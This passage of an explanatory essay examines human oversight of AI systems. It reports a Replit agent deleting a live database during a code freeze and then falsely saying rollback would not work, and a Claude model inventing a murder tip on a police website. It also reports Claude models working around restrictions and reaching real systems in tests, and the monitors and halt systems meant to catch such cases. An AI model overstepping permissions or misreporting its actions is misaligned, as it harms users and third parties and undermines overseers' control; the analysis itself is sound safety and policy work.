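| No independent second check | Present | Present in effect, because crews had no clear rule to follow TCAS | Present |
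| Verdict | Rule out until someone demonstrates equal safety | Change the setting first | Allow, under the exemption |

Skyguide could have fixed its problem by keeping both controllers at work and providing a working backup for the phones. The airliner's problem is harder to fix because the purpose of the proposal is to do without the second pilot for hours.

The terms for an exemption suggest which of that pilot's jobs a machine could take over. An automatic emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure is a narrow action that prevents nearly certain harm, so it could qualify after enough testing. Choosing where to land with a sick passenger, bad weather and a failing system is too open-ended to qualify, so it still needs a second pilot who is awake.

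## AI agents acting on live systems

An AI agent can do almost anything its software tools allow, whereas Auto GCAS can do only one thing. A user gives the agent a goal, and it works toward that goal by running commands, editing files or filling in web forms, choosing each step based on the last result. A wrong command takes effect as soon as it runs, without anyone having to act on it as they would on a chatbot's answer.

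Agents also work too fast for people to keep up. If an agent issues ten commands a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, that person can check a fifth of the commands. A company with 50 such agents would need 250 people to check everything. In practice, agents often run with nobody watching. They can also act on websites and computers that belong to strangers, who may not know that an AI system is involved.

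### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs programs for its users. After he had worked with the agent for nine days, it deleted the app's entire database of executive contacts, according to an account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". When he questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had "panicked" and had run database commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware. This reply is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because an agent's account of its own behavior may be wrong, like any of its other outputs.

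The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data, though the other account credits Replit. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said rollbacks covered "any database changes". A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the database by hand. After an agent makes a serious mistake, its user should ask someone else whether the damage is repairable.

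Lemkin's instructions were already clear, so clearer ones would probably not have helped. In simulated tests, Anthropic found that models often disobeyed direct commands not to do harmful things such as leak sensitive information. Denying an agent access to the live database prevents it from deleting the database by mistake, which an instruction only makes less likely.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He said Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and add a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live program.

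The separation is the most valuable of these changes, because an agent that can reach only a test copy cannot delete live records. A faulty change could still erase real records when somebody transfers it to the live app, but a person can read the changes before that happens, which Lemkin never had the chance to do.

Backups limit the harm if the separation fails. If a platform saves a copy every hour, a deletion destroys half an hour's work on average. The agent must not be able to delete the copies, and somebody should practice restoring them.

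The planning mode comes closest to requiring approval before a deletion, but it protects only users who choose it. A stronger rule would require the platform to hold every command that deletes live data until the user confirms it. The rule should cover only dangerous commands, because a user who had to approve 300 commands a day would soon click through them, as the Citigroup trader did with the 711 warnings, but might well read them if there were only two a day.

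Professional programmers kept test and live data apart long before AI agents existed. But Replit also serves people who build software by describing it to an AI, and many of them would not know to ask for this separation, so it has to be the default.

### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and made up a sighting of someone near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

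The instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions fails whenever its writer forgets one. The opposite rule would forbid everything except reading pages unless someone had approved it. That would have stopped the tip, but it would also block many harmless tasks.

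The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to homicide detectives. Officials did not explain why it was marked, so this may have been luck. If a detective had read it, it would most likely have wasted some time. In the worst case, a detective who already suspected the wrong person might have taken it as confirmation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other incidents. Claude also ran commands on a server, reached data that the owner had restricted, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said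 it was changing its training to make this less likely.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Police records support this for the false tip. Outsiders cannot check it for most of the other cases, because Anthropic did not name the organizations. It had good reasons, since naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and the organizations had asked not to be named. Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

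### Seventy-two days to notice

Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's monitoring did nothing to keep the harm small, so the low impact does not excuse the delay. The nine days between discovery and notification are also hard to defend, since Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip with a phone call.

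Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, it noticed that this search had missed some. Anthropic found the fourth case, from January 2026, in the missed transcripts.

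The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People could not realistically have done this review, since five minutes per transcript would add up to more than 400 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is only moderately reassuring, because a search that catches half of all such incidents would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Claude may also miss the same things as the Claude models it is checking, and the experiments on AI reviewers suggest that this weakness is common.

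### Turning off the internet

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to enable internet access as standard in its hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access as standard.

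OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

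Those 35 seconds are only the time to act. People or monitoring software must first notice the error and decide to stop the job. The same switch would have made no difference to Anthropic's false tip in July, because for 72 days nobody knew there was anything to stop. The delay also matters more when many agents run at once. At ten commands a minute, one agent issues about six more commands in 35 seconds, but a thousand agents issue more than 5,800. Like a trading firm's kill function, the halt cannot undo what has already happened.

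OpenAI's monitoring is meant to detect problems sooner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes software that inspects the model's internal activity each time the model produces a token (a word or part of one). The software sends possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and the reasoning it produced. If these investigators can order a halt themselves, the whole response might take a minute or two. If they have to wake an employee, the time that person takes to respond will probably matter far more than the 35 seconds.

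### Whether the companies ruled out a use

Anthropic's suspension comes close to applying Dietterich's rule. The company stopped a use because it could not control what its agents did, and its condition for resuming is about that control rather than the model's accuracy. OpenAI's ban was made for a similar reason, though it is partly a precaution against more capable models. Neither company has ruled out all use of agents on the internet, and Anthropic's customers can still send Claude to live websites.

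Anthropic could defend the difference by pointing out that its hacking tests run without the safeguards that protect released models. Customers also usually choose the task and have some reason to look at the result. But Haiku 4.5 is a released model, and it sent the false tip during ordinary browsing tasks. A customer's agent could make the same mistake, and the customer might not notice any sooner. A developer that cannot yet supervise its own agents on the web should explain what will protect strangers from its customers' agents.

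The bans need not be permanent, because there is a workable alternative. Anthropic could have given Haiku the same task with a copy of the police page on a closed network, where the tip would have reached nobody. This would have removed the hazard, which is the remedy NASA ranks highest.

However, tests on copied websites may understate how often models misbehave on real ones if models can recognize the copies. In its simulated tests, Anthropic asked Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment, and Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. Some live testing may therefore eventually be worth the risk.

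### What would justify lifting the bans

The companies would need a check that works before an action takes effect, since searching old transcripts can only find harm afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its testing environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should help against break-ins like the four that Anthropic found. But it would probably have missed the false tip, because Haiku had not escaped from anything when it filled in a form on a page it was supposed to visit. Live testing also needs a check on what agents send to other people.

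They would also need evidence that the checks catch errors. Before redeploying an internal model, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. New monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. That is a sensible first test, but developers can tune a monitor to cases they already know, and here the company graded its own misses. A test would be more convincing if an outside group wrote new cases and planted them without warning. If the group planted 60 unwanted actions and the monitor stopped them all, its miss rate on similar actions would probably be below 5 percent.

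Developers could then restore access in stages. At first, agents would only read pages. Later, they would submit forms to websites whose owners had agreed to take part. A daily cap on submissions would limit the harm from anything the monitor missed. Each submission should carry a label identifying it as a test and a phone number to call. With that information, the Philadelphia police could have recognized the tip as a test, discarded it, and called Anthropic the next morning.

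### Verdicts on the agents

| Condition | Replit's agent in July 2025 | Replit's agent with separate data and tested backups | Claude on live websites during tests | Claude on copied websites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | Present, because the deletion took effect at once | Absent for live data | Present, because nobody noticed for 72 days | Absent |
| Lone operator | Present | Present, but with time to read each change | Present in effect, because nobody was watching | May remain |
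| Irreversibility | 1, or 3 without a usable backup | 1 | 1 for the tip, 3 if false information helps to put someone in jail | 0 |
| No independent second check | Present | Absent, because the platform keeps the agent away from live data | Present | May remain |
| Verdict | Change the setting first | Allow | Change the setting first | Allow |

The scores for Replit apply to a database that holds something like a list of contacts. If a hospital gave an agent the same access to patients' records, doctors could lose access to allergy lists for the hour it takes to restore a backup, and a patient could die. The hospital should keep the agent away from live records however good its backups are.

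## General AI rules tested against the four conditions

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to stop live tests and on what terms to resume them. A deployment gate is a rule that an organization must satisfy before it may put an AI system to a given use, so the decision is no longer entirely the organization's own. Trading and weapons have their own gates, but three others apply across many fields. The EU's AI Act covers companies and public bodies, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments, and US memorandum M-25-21 covers federal agencies.

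Each of the three covers part of the four conditions. The AI Act requires two people to verify some face matches, the Canadian directive takes account of reversibility, and the US memorandum has the clearest duty to stop. None requires measuring how long people have to catch an error.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses and imposes duties on a longer list of "high-risk" ones, including many in policing, hiring, credit and migration. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is running, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text. The overseers must be able to interpret an output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system in a way that leaves it "in a safe state". The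 safe-state requirement is a good one because stopping a system is not always safe.

The provision on automation bias is weaker. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. But the doctors in Pakistan seem to have missed many errors despite their training in judging AI output. A provider could comply by putting a warning in the manual, without showing whether anybody catches more errors.

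Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review. A strict regulator could argue that a system whose errors do harm within two seconds cannot go on sale, because nobody can "effectively" oversee it. A provider could answer that oversight only has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The regulator's reading seems closer to the article's purpose, but until a court or an official guideline adopts it, a provider has little reason to measure how long a review takes or how quickly errors do harm. For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

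The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This rules out an overseer who isn't allowed to disagree with the system's output. The article does not say how many overseers are needed, so a deployer could still give one trained person 80 minutes' worth of alerts to review every hour, unless a regulator decided that "support" includes having enough colleagues.

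Deployers must also suspend a system when they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a serious risk. This comes close to "do not deploy", but it depends on somebody noticing the risk. Anthropic took 72 days to notice Claude's false murder tip, so a duty to suspend would have had no effect during that time.

### An assessment without an approval

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must also state the period and frequency of use, but this does not measure time pressure. A city could answer "daily for two years" without disclosing that its staff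 have ten seconds to review each case.

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for a reply. Edmonton's police read their own privacy rules as not requiring them to wait either.

The Act addresses reversibility at a different stage, when the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the criteria the Commission must consider, among them whether a person can override the system and whether its effects are easy to reverse. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. These criteria are sensible, and nearly the ones an assessor would use for a single deployment. But the Commission applies them to whole categories, such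 as tools for ranking job applicants, so it cannot use them to distinguish a police van from a body camera that runs the same software.

### Face matches in Europe

The Act is strictest about identifying people by their faces or bodies at a distance. A deployer may not act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Of the three rules, only this one sets a minimum number of people to check an individual output.

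The two people may not be very independent of each other. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows them to work for the same organization and allows one of them to operate the system. The word "separately" at least suggests that they should not decide together, and a regulator could build on it by requiring one of them to look at evidence other than the pair of faces.

The two-person rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are the fields in which a false match is most likely to get someone detained. Lawmakers may have been thinking of a border guard with a long queue, or an officer with no colleague nearby. But a long queue is a reason to make verification quicker, and if nobody else can check a match, that is a reason to withhold it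 from the officer.

The Act bans live identification by police in public places except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without approval and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if the application is refused.

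This would probably block the body-camera alerts that Edmonton's police have in mind, because their watchlist of about 7,000 people with safety flags is much broader than a search for a specific person. However, the reason would be privacy and proportionality, and the Act could still allow a live alert on a lone officer's camera if it concerned one wanted terrorist. The judge would have to decide whether the search was necessary, but not consider what the officer could do about a false match.

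The Act is less strict about searches of recorded images, like the one that led to Robert Dillon's arrest. Police normally need approval within 48 hours to search recorded images for a suspect, but not to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. That exemption seems to cover an investigator with a picture of an unknown man. Police still may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect based "solely" on the match. Adding a photo lineup would arguably meet that requirement, which would make the Act weaker here than Detroit's rule against arrests based on a match and a lineup alone.

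### The postponed dates

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on live police identification | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including the two-person check | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
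| Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Only those meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance. A private employer could install a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for ten years without meeting the oversight requirements, as long as nobody significantly redesigned it. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding working systems, but it also gives them a reason to install systems early and leave faults uncorrected.

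### Reversibility in the Canadian directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. A November 2024 amendment added that someone must approve the results (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). The directive also covers tools that only support an official's decision, so a department cannot avoid it by keeping a person involved.

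The assessment is a questionnaire with weighted answers. The total score places a project at one of four levels, and the level determines the safeguards. According to an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, decisions with the least impact are "reversible and brief" and those with the most are "irreversible and perpetual". The current Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still covers duration and reversibility, along with the context and the data.

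| Level | Share of possible points | Who may make the final decision | Expert review | Approval to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Up to 25% | The system | None | None |
| 2 | 26–50% | The system | At least one expert | None |
| 3 | 51–75% | A person | At least one expert | The department's top official |
| 4 | 76–100% | A person | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

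Suppose a department wants software to decide whether people should keep a disability pension, and the project scores 110 out of a possible 200 points on the questions about risk. That is 55 percent, which puts the project at level 3, so a person must make the final decision.

The department then answers a second set of questions about consultation and safeguards. If it earns at least 80 percent of the available points, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. This lowers the project's score from 55 to 47 percent (0.85 × 55), which moves it down to level 2. At that level, the software may stop pensions by itself, and the department's top official no longer has to approve it.

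Some of the safeguards, such as a way to appeal, reduce the risk, so the deduction has some basis. But it has a strange result here, because the department's careful preparation has removed the human decision that the original score required. The department should get credit for its safeguards without losing the human decision, which is the most important of them.

Reversibility also has less influence than the descriptions of the levels suggest. If a fully reversible decision scores 1 point on that question and an irreversible one scores 4, the difference is 1.5 percent of the 200 points, which changes the level only if the project is already close to a boundary. Because the scores are added together, low scores for good data and easily explained software could offset the high score for irreversibility and leave an irreversible decision at level 2. The four conditions work differently, since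 good data cannot undo a death caused by a wrong output. A minimum level for irreversible decisions, whatever the rest of the score, would fix this.

Most real projects probably have lower stakes. The Government of Canada's open-data site has an assessment of a machine-learning tool for employment insurance work that lists the level 1 requirements for training, business continuity and approval to operate, all of which are "None". That may well be enough for a tool that only sorts an office's workload.

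The expert review, which the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at levels 2 to 4, is the closest thing in the directive to an independent second check. An expert from outside the project can find a flaw in the design, but won't see the individual decisions the system makes once it is running. The department must consult the expert but doesn't have to follow the advice. No score forbids a use. At the highest level, the Treasury Board can refuse a use, but it has no fixed test for when it should.

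### The US duty to discontinue

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting weapons, and hiring.

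For high-impact uses, the agency must follow seven minimum practices: test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, arrange human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, a comparison that matters most when nobody can check the system.

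If a high-impact use lacks these practices, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. The memorandum also requires an agency to stop using the AI if it cannot properly reduce the risks. This is close to Dietterich's weaker rule, but the memorandum does not treat people's inability to catch errors as a test of whether the risks are under control.

Human oversight must be "suitable", and the system needs a fail-safe only when this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. An agency that has never had fail-safes could read the second condition as an excuse not to add one. A footnote allows for safety mechanisms that must act before anyone can approve them, such as Auto GCAS in an F-16. The agency must still decide what oversight is suitable in those cases, but the footnote does not limit the exemption to narrow actions that do little harm when taken by mistake.

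An independent reviewer must examine the impact assessment. The reviewer works for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. Their comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official can sign even if the reviewer objects. A reviewer who depends on the agency for promotion and cannot stop the project does not provide an independent second check.

There are two ways around the minimum practices:

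- Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible.
- The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB and recertify it every year.

Agencies need some room to test a system before they can finish assessing it. But even a small pilot can do irreversible harm, so the exemption should depend on the harm the system can do as well as the number of people it reaches. Edmonton's police set a better model by holding back the alerts during their trial.

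The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it did not cover the school in Baltimore County or the sheriff in Jacksonville. It also excludes national security systems. By its own terms, it gives the public no rights, so anyone harmed by a non-compliant tool would have to sue under another law.

### What agencies did after the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the practices or stop using the AI. They had less reason than most to be surprised, because they had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Trump and Biden administrations' memoranda to the same decade of advocacy.

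The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the requirements. So the rule stopped some uses, though the public statements don't show which required practice those uses lacked.

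Other agencies met the deadline by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two office assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes were probably correct, since such tools are rarely used to make important decisions. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not published an update.

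Homeland Security matters most here because it runs Mobile Fortify. FedScoop reported in January that agents were already using the app while ICE was still working on its impact assessment. If the assessment was still unfinished on April 3, the memorandum required ICE to stop using the app unless it had a waiver. The department published nothing until July, so outsiders could not tell before then whether it was complying.

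FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department's July inventory filled in most of the missing information about its more than 50 high-impact uses. But ICE had moved a license-plate tool from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on its safeguards, even though the tool had been operating since September 2025. CBP had downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason and had also deleted its safeguard entries. ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond since 2019.

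Agencies used waivers less than any other way around the rule. FedScoop found hardly any and described one in detail, an Energy Department waiver for a document-search tool that was not high-impact. The memorandum requires an agency to publish its reasons for each waiver and for each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. The July inventory gave no reason for CBP's downgrade, so OMB should enforce that requirement. For a pilot, the agency only has to keep a central record of the officer's certification. OMB could require agencies to publish their reasons for pilots too.

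Much depends on how an agency classifies its AI uses, because an agency that finds no high-impact uses has no safeguards to document and nothing to discontinue. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in April, and in September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

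### When human review removes the safeguards

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most AI in hiring, including tools that evaluate applicants, is not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM considers an official's review to be the basis of the decision if the official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work.

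That is reasonable if the review really is independent. But once an agency decides the tool is not high-impact, it no longer has to test it before deployment or monitor it for harm, so it may never find out whether its officials catch the errors. In the European experiment with personnel and banking staff, the people making the final decision followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one.

The AI Act has a similar exemption. A tool on the high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider makes that judgment itself, and must document and register it. Tools that profile individuals can't use the exemption, and that will rule out many hiring systems.

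Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a summary or recommendation can heavily influence a hiring decision even when a person makes it. A simple remedy would be to let agencies claim the exemption only if their officials reject most of the wrong recommendations that testers plant among the real ones, which would show that their review is independent in practice. If the officials accept most of them, the tool is the principal basis for the decision.

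### Ben Green's proposal

Ben Green had argued for such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some emphasize that officials may depart from its advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

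Green's main objection is that all of these policies assume people can provide reliable oversight, while most of the evidence suggests they can't. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Officials who can override a system's advice often do so in the wrong cases. And few policies that call for "meaningful" oversight explain how to recognize it.

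The second objection is that weak oversight can be worse than none. It gives the public a false sense of security, so an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm it could not otherwise have defended. It also shifts blame to the person at the end of the process. The Army board similarly recommended reprimanding the Patriot battalion's tactical director.

Green proposes to regulate the institution instead of relying on the individual overseer. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to make the change, as do Dietterich's stricter rule and Europe's aviation regulator in the case of single-pilot flight.

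Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A named official gives people someone to complain to, and can explain a decision or show mercy. These are good reasons to keep an official involved. But the official can do all of this without catching wrong outputs, so an agency shouldn't count them as a safety measure until it has tested whether they catch errors.

The evidence is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Emergency nurses who usually agreed with a triage tool seem to have made better decisions than the tool when they overruled it, and the Cardiff officers caught the false matches that the van's operators had missed. These successes support Green's call for evidence, because they show that people's ability to catch a system's errors depends on the setting.

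Public approval is harder to defend as a safety test. Voters or councilors can judge whether they want the police to scan faces, but they cannot tell from a hearing whether an officer will notice a false match. They may also approve a dangerous system because it is popular. It makes more sense to use the public approval stage to decide whether a use is legitimate, and a drill to decide whether people can catch the system's errors.

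### The case against stricter gates

Opponents of stricter gates worry first about cost. A small agency may have nobody who knows how to test an AI system, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with few resources may struggle to build the required safeguards. Some of these agencies run the tools that matter most to poor people. The EU explained its postponement by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The same amendment replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning, partly to spare smaller companies.

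Most offices could run the most important test here in a week or two. If testers plant 29 errors and the reviewers catch them all, the miss rate is probably below 10 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Showing a miss rate below 1 percent takes about 300 planted errors, and only a dangerous use would justify that much work. A central team could run these tests for agencies that lack the staff.

Delay is the stronger objection, because people lose the benefit of a good system while they wait for it. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argues that failing to adopt AI may already be compromising the "efficiency and quality" of federal hiring, and its chief information officer, Adam Starr, has called some agencies "overly cautious". Delay can also lead to deaths. One tool that Homeland Security retired had helped the Coast Guard detect people in distress in the water. The inventory apparently gives no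 reason for retiring it, so the tool may not have worked. If it did work and only the paperwork was missing, retiring it was a bad result.

A short calculation shows when a delay is worth accepting. Suppose a gate stops every harmful system and merely delays the good ones. It does more good than harm when

*p* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *d*

Here *p* is the share of proposed systems that are harmful, *h* is the monthly harm from one of them, and *t* is the number of months it would run before somebody stopped it. A good system brings a monthly benefit *b*, and the gate delays it by *d* months. Suppose the benefit is $10,000 a month, the delay is three months, and a harmful system would run for a year. If a harmful system did $10,000 of harm a month, the gate would be worthwhile only if more than 20 percent of proposals were harmful. At $100,000 of harm a month, the threshold falls to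 about 2.4 percent.

So it makes sense to use a quick review for tools whose mistakes are easy to repair, and to require a longer review before deployment for tools whose mistakes can kill or imprison someone. If the longer review misses some harmful systems, the delay is justified only when a larger share of the systems reviewed are harmful. This is another reason to test oversight directly instead of reading descriptions of it.

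The third worry is that compliance will exist only on paper, and the US experience gives this some support. Anex-Ries said the exercise should not be "box-checking" to satisfy OMB, but an agency can fill in every field without finding out whether its reviewers notice mistakes. Adding more fields would make this worse. A drill is harder to fake, provided someone outside the program plants the errors and publishes the share that reviewers miss.

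OPM reminds agencies in its memo that a high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption", and Anex-Ries, a critic of OPM, makes the same point in arguing that agencies should use the label more often. If they are right, agencies lose less by applying the label than the cautious ones feared. The label does become a prohibition when an agency cannot put the safeguards in place, and it should become one for an irreversible use that nobody can check.

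### The three rules compared

The entries show what each text requires, which may differ from what agencies and companies do.

| | EU AI Act | Canadian directive | M-25-21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | No minimum time, but overseers must be able to intervene or stop the system | Not among the listed factors that set the impact level | No minimum time, and some safety mechanisms may act before anyone approves |
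| Lone operator | Two people for remote biometric matches, with an exception for policing and borders | No minimum number of people | No minimum number of people, but operators need training |
| Irreversibility | A criterion for extending the high-risk list, not for each use | One factor in the impact level | No scale, but appeals where appropriate |
| Independent second check | A judge or independent authority approves live police identification, but does not check each match | Expert review of the system at levels 2 to 4, without a veto | A reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the system, without a veto |
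| Does failing mean "do not deploy"? | Yes for banned uses and for high-risk systems that break the requirements, once those apply | Only until the department completes the assessment and the steps for its level, since no score rules out a use | Yes for high-impact uses without the minimum practices, except pilots and waivers |
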